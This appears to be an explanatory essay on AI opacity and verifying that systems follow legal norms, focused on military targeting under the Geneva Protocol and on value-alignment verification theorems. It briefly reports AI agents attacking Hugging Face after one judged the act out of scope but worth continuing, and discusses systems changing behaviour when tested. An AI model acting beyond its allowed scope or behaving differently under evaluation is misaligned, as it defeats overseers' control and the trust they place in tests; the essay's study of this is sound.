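# Opaque AI systems and the difficulty of verifying that they follow legal and ethical norms, with military use as the hard case

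## What makes an AI system a black box?

In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose internal process is not. Many of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems fit that description even when nobody is hiding anything. A developer can inspect every number in the system and repeat every step of the calculation and still be unable to explain why it flagged one photograph and not another, a condition researchers call opacity.

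Opacity becomes a practical problem when a system has to follow a rule. For example, a bank may not turn down a borrower because of her race. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, an army may attack only military targets. Anyone checking a system against such rules wants to know what it responds to, but can't find out simply by inspecting an opaque system. War is the hard case because a mistake can kill and much of the information an outside checker would need is secret.

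Two kinds of military system matter here. A decision-support system informs or recommends a military decision that a human then makes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it.

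### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Programmers write the rules of a conventional program, but for a neural network, the kind of system behind most recent advances in AI, they write only the general form of a calculation and leave some of its numbers unspecified. A separate procedure, training, uses examples to set these numbers, which are called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply a quantity as it passes from one step of the calculation to the next.

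A toy network, invented for this purpose, makes the arithmetic visible. It sorts vehicles into military and civilian from two measurements, engine heat and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It first computes two intermediate quantities, called hidden units, and then combines them into a score:

h₁ = max(0, heat + length − 1)

h₂ = max(0, heat − length)

score = 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

A positive score means "military". For a vehicle with heat 0.9 and length 0.6, the first hidden unit is 0.5 and the second is 0.3, so the score is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the network labels the vehicle military. The network has nine parameters (three constants and six weights, four of which apply to the inputs and are each 1 or −1).

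Training sets those nine numbers. The developer picks an objective, which here could be the squared gap between the score and a target of 1 for military vehicles and −1 for civilian ones. The vehicle above scores 0.8 against a target of 1, so the squared gap is 0.04. Calculus then gives the direction to move each parameter to shrink the gap. For the weight of 2 on the first hidden unit, the slope is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.2, so the weight should go up. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 2.02, and that change alone raises the score to 0.81. In practice, all nine parameters shift together, and the procedure repeats over thousands or millions of labelled examples without anyone deciding that heat minus length should count towards classifying a vehicle as military.

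A person can still see the entire behaviour of a network with nine numbers by plotting heat against length and shading the region where the score is positive. She would soon notice that the network misclassifies some very hot, very short objects. An object with heat 0.9 and length 0.1 scores 0.3, which counts as military, so the network would label a bonfire as military.

But even here, the parameters do not contain a reason for the network's classifications. Suppose that the military vehicles in the training examples had their engines running and the civilian ones did not. Training would then produce a network that detects running engines. Distinguishing it from a network that had learned a feature that reliably identifies military vehicles would require looking beyond the nine parameters, at the training examples and at vehicles outside the training set.

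A large network also can't be plotted on squared paper as the toy network can. The toy network has two inputs, while even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has ten thousand, and the hidden units feed further hidden units through many layers. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that neural networks have millions and sometimes billions of parameters, and that a single prediction can involve millions of operations. Reading a billion parameters at one a second would take about 32 years and would explain little, because learning that one weight equals −0.013 tells the reader nothing about the reason for a prediction. People who ask for a reason want a description in terms they could argue about, such as the shape of a gun barrel, and the file of parameters has no entry for gun barrels. Interpretability researchers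 try to recover such descriptions from a network's internal computations, but their results are still partial.

### Right for the wrong reason

The worry about running engines has a well-documented counterpart in medicine. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, a study of networks they had trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They trained one network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% of the NIH images.

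On new images from the same two places, the network's AUC was 0.931. Given a random pair of one ill and one healthy patient, it scored the ill patient higher about 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUC fell to 0.815.

Zech and colleagues then showed that a network could identify which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the institution helps predict pneumonia if one has thirty times the pneumonia rate of the other. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images, but this shortcut was useless on the images from Indiana.

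Different machines or different patients could also explain a drop between hospitals, so a follow-up experiment tested the effect of pneumonia rates. When the researchers rebalanced the training images so that both institutions had the same pneumonia rate, performance held up in Indiana. When they made one institution's rate ten times the other's, performance improved on the home institutions but not in Indiana. The network's score of 0.815 is far better than chance, but part of its apparent skill came from recognising the hospital, which would have raised its score in a test on the home institutions.

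Military systems may fail in the same way. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the rapid loss of performance outside the training data as "brittleness", and notes that changes a human would think irrelevant can cause it. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The mechanism is the one that Zech and colleagues measured. Opacity makes such failures harder to catch in advance, because a checker cannot look up which features the model relies on.

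### Sources of opacity, and who faces them

The mathematics of a system is one of three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified in 2016, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates her list. A company or state may conceal how a system works, the people examining it may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the system may optimise over so many dimensions at once that its workings do not match the scale and style of human reasoning. Sullivan expects military AI to have all three problems and considers the mismatch with human reasoning the most serious.

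The list is useful because the remedies differ. Giving an inspector access ends concealment for that inspector. Hiring an engineer, or training the lawyer, deals with missing knowledge. Neither fixes the mismatch, so a government can hand over every file and still not have explained its system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same approach to AI governance and adds further sources of opacity, including strategic behaviour by the system under oversight, which access alone would not fix.

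Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw a different distinction. A system is opaque *in practice* for a person who could understand it given more skill or time. They stress that this can include experts, who may be able to follow the computation but have too many weights to examine. If the developer retrains the model every few weeks or months, a review can be out of date before it is finished. A system is opaque *in principle* when no human, developer or user, can understand it. They say this can happen when the governing mathematics is not yet known, when the layers have no meaning that humans can identify, or when the system rewrites its own program while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code ran.

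Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses. They seem right about the first sense, but their reasons don't fully support the second, opacity in principle. "Not yet known" describes the current state of research, which could change. For a program that rewrites itself, good logging might at least supply the missing record. It is probably safer to take "in principle" to mean that nobody can understand these systems now and nobody has shown that anyone ever will. That is still a serious problem for a commander who must decide this year, but it leaves open the possibility that interpretability research could make these systems less opaque.

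In both schemes, opacity depends on the person as well as the system. The developer has the parameters and the training data, but still faces the mismatch and the sheer volume. The operator usually has only a screen display, perhaps a box around a vehicle and a confidence figure. A lawyer reviewing the system needs to know whether it will treat an ambulance as a target, and depends on engineers to translate test results into legal terms. The person affected, perhaps a loan applicant or someone walking through a drone's field of view, sees the outcome but may never learn that software contributed to it.

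People with more technical knowledge of a system are not always better at anticipating its behavior. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, observes that pilots and tank commanders learn to sense when something is wrong with their machines, even when they can't identify the sign that alerted them. An operator with a year's experience might foresee a system's mistakes better than the engineer who built it. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a digest of work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, likewise treat understandability as dependent on the person and the environment of use.

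### Opacity, unpredictability and autonomy

People often conflate three complaints about military AI: that nobody understands it, that nobody knows what it will do, and that nobody is in charge of it. Each can be true without the others. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes the first two, asking both that a system do what people expect and that it do so for reasons they can understand.

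To show opacity on its own, Wood imagines a military system whose workings nobody can follow. Engineers test it under a great many conditions, and it always functions as intended. If it only makes recommendations and a person decides, the system is not autonomous, and it is predictable within the conditions tested. But Wood thinks that opaque systems always remain somewhat unpredictable to their users.

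An unguided artillery shell is the reverse case. The ballistics are in textbooks and a human chose the target, yet wind and small differences in the propellant scatter the rounds, so no one can predict exactly where the next one will land.

For autonomy alone, consider the guns that defend against incoming projectiles. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from a Dutch peace organisation, names the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx as early autonomous weapons and reports that they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer designs. According to the ICRC, air-defence systems of this type generally run on simple rule-based software, and those that defend warships against missiles operate in controlled environments against clearly defined targets. An engineer can read the rule, and the crew knows what will set it off. (A landmine is autonomous and simple too, but whoever lays it cannot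 know who will step on it.)

People worry about the combination of opacity and autonomy, and Wood and Rebera show why by placing the same software in two settings. In both, an opaque recognition tool flags an unarmed man as a threat. In the first, a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. This check depends on the guard's attention and his willingness to overrule a machine. In the second, the tool is part of a weapon that engages whatever it identifies as a threat, possibly out of radio range, with no such check. The user could not have restricted the weapon to situations where the tool works, because its opacity kept him from knowing where it fails.

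### Alignment, verification and trust

Value alignment is the match between what a system's outputs tend to bring about across situations and a stated standard, such as a body of law, an ethical principle or a commander's lawful intent. It does not require the machine to want anything. The standard has to be stated because a system can meet one and miss another. Wood describes a weapon that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides munitions into them while taking no account of civilians nearby. This weapon is well aligned with the order to destroy vehicles but not with the law of war. A weapon that struck less often because its designers had built in restraint could be better aligned with that law.

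Verification means establishing that a system meets its standard, either by proof or by evidence strong enough for the use in question. A proof covers every possible input. For the toy network, it can be proved that raising the heat never lowers the score, because neither hidden unit falls as heat rises and both feed into the score with positive weights. But a proof about heat, length and a score could not establish that the network picks out only military vehicles, because nobody has defined "military" in terms of heat and length. The same problem arises with most legal standards, however good the mathematics gets.

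Statistical testing uses a sample of cases to support a claim about the rest. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without an error, a tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand, provided that the trials resemble the conditions of use. The pneumonia network's trials did not resemble the conditions in which it was used.

Trust, by contrast, is an attitude of the person who relies on the system. Wood, drawing on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, separates performance trust (is it capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?), and argues that neither requires transparency. People trust one another without being able to inspect each other's thinking. This seems correct as an account of trust, but it doesn't settle whether the trust is deserved. The doctors at the two home hospitals, for example, would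 have had good reason to trust the pneumonia network. An operator may trust a system because of long experience with it, yet a lawyer or an investigator may have no way to check whether that trust is deserved.

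## Which legal and ethical norms would the system have to follow?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the most detailed written standard for attacks in war. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules on attack, and much of the content of those rules is customary law that binds states outside the treaty. The diplomats who drafted the treaty had human commanders in mind, and its main rules depend on judgments that a commander makes with incomplete information.

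### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. Article 52 limits attacks on objects to those that make an effective contribution to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because of that last condition, an object's status can change. *The Canadian Forces Code of Conduct*, by the Government of Canada, gives the example of a bridge, which may well be a military objective in an armed conflict but is unlikely to be one during a peace support operation. Even a sharp photograph of the bridge isn't enough to determine its status.

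A person's status can also change. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, but the treaty doesn't define direct participation. Sullivan's Lieber Institute article quotes a US naval handbook that says international law has no definition of it, and that combatants have to make an "honest determination" from the facts they have.

The German Federal Prosecutor General (2015) had to decide this about real people after a US drone strike in Pakistan on 4 October 2010 killed several men, including one from Germany whom the decision calls B.E. Insurgents wear no uniform, so the prosecutor looked at what each man did. Someone whom an armed group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight for it continuously has a "continuous combat function" and is a lawful target even between battles or before his first one. B.E. had weapons, training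 and a fixed date for a suicide mission. Some of the other dead were unidentified bodyguards, and the prosecutor counted them as fighters because of that job. A drone's camera would show few of these facts, and some of the evidence about B.E., in videotaped messages, came out only after his death.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", so both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes the rule as an absolute ceiling on expected civilian harm. The rule sets no figure for that ceiling, and *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes that IHL has no pre-defined table for calculating proportionality.

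Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Deciding what is feasible requires judgment. Marchant, in *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz*, asks how much knowledge is enough for a lawful attack, and observes that targeting protocols are among the most secret documents any military holds.

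Article 50 of the Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. If a recognition system labels someone a combatant with 92% confidence, its user still has to decide whether the remaining 8% counts as doubt.

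### The reasonable commander

States judge a commander by what she could have known when she decided. Under the *Canadian LOAC Manual* (2001), which covers the law of armed conflict, the test is whether she did what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available to her. The German Federal Ministry of Defence, in its 2013 manual on the same body of law, rules out judging the decision in retrospect by the actual course of events. Because a strike that kills a family may be lawful and a reckless strike that hurts nobody may be unlawful, an AI system's casualty record alone doesn't show whether it followed the law.

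Sullivan cites two national statements to show how much of this depends on human judgment. Under paragraph 415 of Canada's 2001 manual, an advantage is concrete and direct when a commander has an "honest and reasonable expectation" that her attack will help the wider operation succeed. *Objects*, a newer handbook chapter by the Government of Canada, keeps the phrase and adds that the expectation must be based on more than speculation. According to the German statement, "no abstract calculations [are] possible" in assessing military advantage. This statement does not appear among the general rules on attack in the 2013 German manual, so its attribution to Germany relies on Sullivan.

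The two manuals even define the advantage differently. In Germany's, it is what the attack as a whole is expected to achieve, while in Canada's it is what the whole campaign or operation is expected to achieve. A single strike could therefore be judged to offer a greater advantage under the Canadian manual.

Sullivan considers the German phrase strong evidence against programming the assessment. It is a good argument against using a formula, but a weaker one against using a neural network, which could learn from examples of commanders' decisions. However, the developer would need many examples labelled with the right answers, and for some norms nobody has such a collection.

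### Turning a norm into a test

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". Most of a rule's content is fixed in advance, while much of a standard's content is left to whoever applies it.

The prohibition on attacking someone who has surrendered works mostly like a rule. Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes a soldier who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend herself because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts as long as she commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

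A tester might turn that into an item by giving the system twelve seconds of invented drone footage in which a soldier drops her rifle, raises both hands and walks slowly towards the camera. The correct response is to hold fire from the moment her surrender is clear until the clip ends. In a companion clip, she picks the rifle back up and aims it, and the system is then allowed to attack. Companion clips are needed because a system that never fired at anyone would otherwise get full marks.

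To pass, the system could be required to make no attacks on surrendering soldiers in 3,000 independent clips. By the earlier calculation for error-free trials, that result would support 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand in conditions like those in the footage. The treaty does not set an acceptable rate of shooting people who have surrendered, so someone has to choose one and justify it.

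Some judgment is still needed, because Article 41 also covers a person whom the attacker *should* have recognised as out of the fight, and smoke or distance can make that arguable. The tester could show every clip to a panel of military lawyers and keep only those on which they all agree. This would leave the hard cases untested, but there would still be plenty of clips with a right answer.

We can try the same with "not excessive". Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a house, there is a 50% chance that eight people are at home, and a strike would kill half of them if they are. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.5 × 8 × 0.5 = 2. Testers could check such estimates against records of past strikes, and a system might become very good at making them.

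The difficulty lies in weighing the military advantage. Say the launcher would kill three soldiers over the coming week if it were not destroyed. If one soldier saved justifies one expected civilian death, the limit is three expected civilian deaths and the strike passes. If it takes two soldiers saved, the limit is 1.5 and the strike fails. The Protocol doesn't specify a ratio, so a tester who picks one is making law. Measuring the advantage in soldiers' lives is also a choice, and the figure of three would fall to almost zero if the army planned to withdraw tomorrow.

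It is even uncertain which people to count. If two wounded enemy soldiers are lying in the house, nobody may attack them directly, but Sari and Tinkler point out in *Collateral Damage and the Enemy* that the relevant treaty rules do not specify whether incidental harm to such people has any limit.

The panel of lawyers could also judge proportionality in extreme cases. Levelling a full hospital to kill one rifleman is excessive on any reading, while the German prosecutor in the B.E. case thought that destroying a house with several enemy fighters and no civilian deaths was in no way disproportionate. Testers can use cases like these, and a system that fails them should not proceed. In less extreme cases, experts given the same facts may disagree because they weigh them differently. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025), an opinion article, describes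 officials who argued that IHL permits higher civilian casualties if the survival of the state of Israel is at stake. A panellist who accepted that argument would allow far more civilian casualties than one who rejected it.

Court decisions also give testers few examples of strikes judged excessive or not excessive. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law calls international case law on targeting scarce and sketchy, and adds that outsiders have limited access to the military information needed for an independent assessment. The decisions that do exist often don't settle whether the harm was excessive. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had captured near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. According to the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (2015), the federal prosecutor found no war crime of disproportionate attack because the mental element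 was missing. German law requires that the attacker definitely anticipate disproportionate harm. Because that finding concerns what the colonel expected, a tester can't use the case as an example of a strike that was "not excessive". The European Court of Human Rights' *Hanan v. Germany* records that nobody established how many people died, although Germany made payments for 91 dead.

### Whose wishes, and which norms?

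IHL is only one candidate for what a military system should be aligned with. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished five others: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reproduces his list. The differences between the five become clear when an order is unlawful. Suppose that a commander tells a weapon system to leave no survivors in a trench, an order that Article 40 forbids anyone to give, and a soldier in the trench raises his hands.

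| Target | What the system would follow | Response to the raised hands |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The words of the order | Attack |
| Intentions | What the commander meant | Attack, if he meant it literally |
| Preferences | What his past choices suggest he wants | Attack, if he has chosen this before |
| Interests | What is good for him, whatever he wants | Probably hold fire, since he risks prosecution |
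| Values | A moral view, his own or a society's | Depends on whose view |
| Law | The Protocol | Hold fire |

A system could follow this commander's instructions, intentions and preferences perfectly and commit a war crime as a result. The standard for a military system therefore cannot simply be what the commander wants, so the definition of alignment used here refers to a commander's *lawful* intent.

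Lawful acts can be ethically doubtful too. A nineteen-year-old conscript bathing in a river, with his rifle out of reach on the bank, is a combatant who hasn't surrendered, so the ordinary rules permit an attack. Many soldiers would still hesitate, and some moral views would forbid the attack if he could easily be captured. In the B.E. case, the German prosecutor considered a legal principle that capture may have to come before killing if it creates no extra risk, and concluded that it applies mainly where the attacking side controls the territory. Outside such territory, a system could follow the law whether it shot the conscript or spared him, so whoever designs the system or gives it orders needs some further standard to decide.

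### The case for law

Researchers have recently organised a field that aims to build AI systems of all kinds to follow legal rules, principles and methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field, which puts the law into the design of the system itself rather than regulating the companies that make AI.

Law could guide the design of AI systems in three ways. The first is to require a system to comply with the relevant law when it acts. A system that writes advertisements would refrain from fraud even if the fraud statute applies only to humans. The second is to borrow legal methods of interpretation. Developers give their models principles such as "uphold fairness" with only a few examples, while judges have long practice in working out what a vague text requires in a new case. The third is to borrow legal structures. Under agency law,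 for example, an employee must sometimes ask the employer for clarification before acting, and a designer could build a weapon system that stops and queries an order for similar reasons.

Kolt and colleagues prefer law to the company-written policies and individual user preferences that developers mostly train systems on today. Their main reason is legitimacy, because laws in a democracy come from a public process that people can take part in and contest. People who disagree about whether an act is moral can often still find out, through a formal procedure, whether it is legal. Law also has ways of ranking competing considerations, and courts have tested it against thousands of real disputes, so it is far more detailed than a company's list of principles. But Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and expect other approaches to supplement it.

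These arguments are convincing for fraud or copyright but weaker for targeting. They rely on the law being detailed, but that detail comes from litigation, and few courts have ruled on what counts as excessive harm. The Protocol also has a weaker democratic basis, since governments of every kind negotiated it. Kolt and colleagues list the choice of jurisdiction as an open design decision, and a coalition would face it immediately if its Canadian and German members shared one system but measured military advantage over different spans. They also point out that concepts such as intent don't transfer neatly to machines. The Canadian test requires an *honest* expectation, and it is unclear what would make a software estimate honest. Even so, a system in the trench case would reach the right answer by following the law rather than the commander's wishes.

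### Does a stable target exist?

Großmann doubts that any of this can yield a well-defined target, arguing that human values and intentions do not define a single, fixed standard. People disagree about what the standard should be. Even after they choose one, it is hard to find out what humans want and what an action will cause. The standard also changes over time, partly because living with AI systems may lead people to accept behaviour they would once have rejected, which changes how they judge those systems.

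The last reason applies rather well to the reasonable commander. If a generation of officers learns to estimate civilian harm by relying on software, their sense of a reasonable decision will come partly from that software. Anyone who then checked the software against the judgment of reasonable commanders would find good agreement, but that agreement would be weaker evidence of compliance than it appeared.

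In a 2025 work that Großmann discusses, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reply that AI can be aligned with principles produced by a fair process, so that people who hold different values don't have to identify the one correct set. Großmann grants that this is more plausible, but argues that it only shifts the disagreement to what makes a process fair.

He is right that it moves the problem, though the move seems worth making. People argue endlessly about whether electoral systems are fair and still manage to look up which laws their parliaments passed. Once a process has produced a text, a checker can compare a system with the text as it stood on a given date. Großmann's own position leaves room for this. He wants evaluators to fix the target in advance and not reconstruct it from bad outcomes, just as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time, and he accepts that developers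 can sometimes specify narrow targets explicitly. (He has a separate argument, from the limits of computation, that nobody can guarantee compliance even then.)

The answer varies by norm. States have settled the surrender rule well enough for someone to write thousands of test items from it. For "excessive", Großmann's complaint holds across the whole middle range. A fair process has already been tried, and the states that drafted the Protocol agreed on the word without setting the ratio.

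### Complying with a norm and holding it

Suppose two weapon systems both pass the surrender test and behave identically in every clip. The first holds fire whenever it detects raised hands, and the second whenever it detects signs that a person can no longer fight or has stopped fighting. But the first system would shoot an unconscious soldier, whom Article 41 also protects, because he can't raise his hands.

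The second system comes closer to holding the norm as a value. For a machine, this can mean simply that whatever the norm protects guides its behaviour across situations, including untested and unobserved ones, without implying feelings or beliefs. Some researchers want more. Großmann cites work by Keswani and colleagues on "cognitive alignment", which would have a system make the same choices as a person, weigh the same factors and follow a similar reasoning process.

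An AI system can state a norm accurately and still break it. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes a message from an investigation by the research organisation METR, in which one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but recommended continuing because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it too. Kolt and colleagues point out that most current legal evaluations measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, not whether the systems obey the law while doing other work.

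For many purposes compliance is enough. A traffic court doesn't consider whether a driver believes in the speed limit. A ship's defensive gun doesn't need to hold any norms if engineers can read its few rules and the crew switches it on only against incoming missiles. The difference between complying with a norm and holding it matters when a system will meet situations its testers did not foresee, or could behave differently when unobserved, because past compliance is then weak evidence about the next case. It also matters where the law leaves a choice. At the river, one weapon system might spare the conscript and the other kill him, even if both complied fully with the Protocol.

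## Why can passing tests not prove that a system has the right values?

A behavioural test measures only what a system does or says in a finite number of trials. The surrender clips are such a test, and a weapon system that passed it could still have faults that nobody thought to test for. Whether any test could rule out all such faults is partly a mathematical question.

### Aligned in every state

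Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, tried to design a short test made up of questions that a person could give to any robot and that only an aligned robot would pass. To prove anything about such a test, they needed a precise definition of alignment. They took it from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards.

At each moment the robot's world is in some state, such as "vehicle ahead, two people beside it". The robot's policy determines which action it takes in each state, or how likely each action is. The human's reward function gives every state a number for how good or bad it is. The value of a policy from a given state is the total reward the human can expect if the robot starts there and follows the policy, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The robot is *ε-value aligned* if

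Vbest(s) − Vrobot(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where Vbest(s) is the value of the best possible policy from state s and Vrobot(s) is the value of the robot's own. So wherever the robot starts, its choices cost the human at most ε. If ε is zero, the alignment is exact.

A good average isn't enough, because the condition has to hold in every state. A robot that acts perfectly in 999 states and disastrously in the thousandth is not aligned for any small ε. This fits the law of war fairly well, since sparing 999 prisoners does not make it legal to shoot one more. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise argues that because a safety claim has to rule out failures, the 0.1% of cases a system got wrong are more informative than its score of 99.9%.

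The definition assumes that the human's reward function is given. There is no agreed reward function for proportionality, so the results that follow apply only once someone has chosen the numbers for one.

### What a finite number of answers leaves open

Suppose a tester can only put a robot in a state and observe its action, repeating this as often as she likes. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of these observations can establish exact alignment, even in a world with only a handful of states and actions.

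The proof uses a robot that acts at random. In one state, it takes a forbidden action with probability p, so n independent trials in that state all look fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, that probability is 37% after 100 trials and 0.7% after 500. It shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so however long the test, some misaligned robot has a chance of passing it.

The result rules out only certainty. A tester who accepts a 0.7% chance of missing this particular fault can stop after 500 trials. The result also depends on the robot behaving randomly. If the tester somehow knew that the robot always did the same thing in the same state, she could test each state once and be finished.

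But she would need a robot with few enough states to test every one. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, is about 24,000 digits long. Anyone testing a system that has a camera is therefore generalising from images it has processed to images it hasn't, even if its behaviour isn't random.

### Choosing the question

Generalising is easier if something connects the cases. Suppose a human commander and a system both score an option as a weighted sum of mission progress and civilian harm, and accept it if the total is above zero, the score for doing nothing. Both give progress a weight of 1, but the human gives harm a weight of −10 and the system gives it −3.

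| Option | Progress | Harm | Human's score | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 − 10 = −8 (refuse) | 2 − 3 = −1 (refuse) |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 5 − 10 = −5 (refuse) | 5 − 3 = +2 (accept) |

A tester who asks only about the first option will see perfect agreement, even if she asks a thousand variations on it, because the two scores have different signs only when there are between 3 and 10 units of progress for each unit of harm. The second option falls in that range, so a single question about it reveals the disagreement.

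Better questions also show how much the system's values could still differ from the human's. If a system refuses an option with progress 9 and harm 1 but accepts one with progress 11 and harm 1, its harm weight must be between −9 and −11. The weight could still be −9.5, in which case the system would wrongly accept an option with progress 9.7 and harm 1, but the loss by the human's own scoring would be only 0.3. For any decision that involves one unit of harm, the loss would stay below 1. Two well-chosen questions can therefore set a limit that a thousand badly chosen ones cannot, as long as the system really does work by adding up two fixed weights.

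Brown and colleagues found something similar in a simulated island world, where a robot had to reach a goal square without entering the water. Two questions were enough to verify any robot that met their assumptions. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering over land, and the other that it preferred crossing land to crossing water. They also tried a simpler method, asking the robot what it would do in each state where the choice of action matters a lot. This produced many redundant questions, because the same consideration often determines the right action in several neighbouring states.

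On a larger scale, Nayebi (2026) shows in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* that a finite sample from a large task space systematically under-covers rare states with high losses. He concludes that overseers should concentrate their checks on the parts of the task space that matter most for safety instead of spreading them evenly. This seems right, though it requires knowing where those parts are. The tester in the example could pick her second question because she could see both sets of weights.

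### When a short test is enough

The island robot is one case of a general theorem. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot and the human use the same features (the quantities that the reward function adds up, such as progress and harm), and that each feature has a fixed weight. They also assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are best under its own weights. A tester can then verify the robot's values exactly with a modest number of questions. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards for particular states, its estimates of long-run value, or its preferences between possible courses of action.

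This method uses each comparison between a right action and a wrong one to rule out the weights that would favour the wrong one. The tester then checks whether the robot's weights are among those that remain. They need not equal the human's. For example, if the two options in the table were the only ones, any harm weight more negative than −5 would produce the right behaviour.

A second theorem covers a family of environments that share the same states and human reward function. The tester builds two artificial environments in which every state offers a choice between staying put and taking a gamble. The gamble leads either to the state the human likes best or to the one she likes least. Suppose she values those two states at 1 and 0, and a third at 0.6. In the first environment, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.55, so an aligned robot in the third state should stay.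 In the second, the probability is 0.65, so it should gamble. A robot that does both must value the third state between 0.55 and 0.65.

If the robot passes in every state, the theorem guarantees that it is ε-aligned across the entire family. With a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts for 90% of the previous step's), this margin of 0.05 gives an ε of 1, out of a possible total of 10. Brown and colleagues count this as two queries, which understates the testing involved, because each query requires the robot's whole policy, including an answer for every state.

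They also tried the approach in a driving simulation, generating tests from a set of stated preferences between manoeuvres. With preferences from a simulated human, the best tests distinguished aligned from misaligned reward weights with 100% accuracy, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%. A single pilot is weak evidence, but in practice the tests would have to work with real people's preferences.

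The assumption of rationality is weak on its own. As Brown and colleagues point out, any behaviour is rational for a robot whose weights are all zero, since it has no reason to prefer one action to another. The more important assumption is that one fixed set of weights determines both the system's answers in the test and its actions everywhere else. Ordinary training of a neural network doesn't guarantee this. A network might in effect weigh harm at −10 in daylight footage and at −3 in night footage. If the tester asks only about daylight scenes, the network's answers will fit a single set of weights, and she will draw the wrong conclusion about how it weighs harm at night.

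The assumption that features are shared is a bigger problem, and Brown and colleagues call it their biggest assumption. A network may compute a quantity that tracks civilian harm while people are visible but drops to zero when they go indoors. Even if the network gave that quantity exactly the right weight, it would still bomb an occupied house.

They reply that features can be as complex as a designer likes, including ones that a deep network has learned, and that some robots can now detect when their features fail to explain a person's feedback and ask for more. They add that a rough match between the features may be enough for a useful test. This is fair if a robot's designers chose its features or can at least list them. But a tester can't look up the features of an opaque network, so she would have to assume part of what she wants to check. She would also have to assume that the system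 lacks evaluation awareness, meaning that it doesn't change its behaviour in response to signs of testing.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, objects more broadly to using behaviour to judge whether AI is "aligned" or "ethical". He thinks these properties belong only to an agent that acts intentionally, understands the norms that apply to it and bears the consequences of what it does, and that no current system qualifies. This standard is probably too demanding for a weapons inspector. She needs to know whether the weapon will spare the wounded next month, and a reliable answer would be useful even if the weapon understood nothing.

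### Counting error-free trials

A tester who makes no assumptions about weights and features can still count failures. The tester can then use the expression from the impossibility proof to calculate the chance that a system with a known failure rate completes a test without an error.

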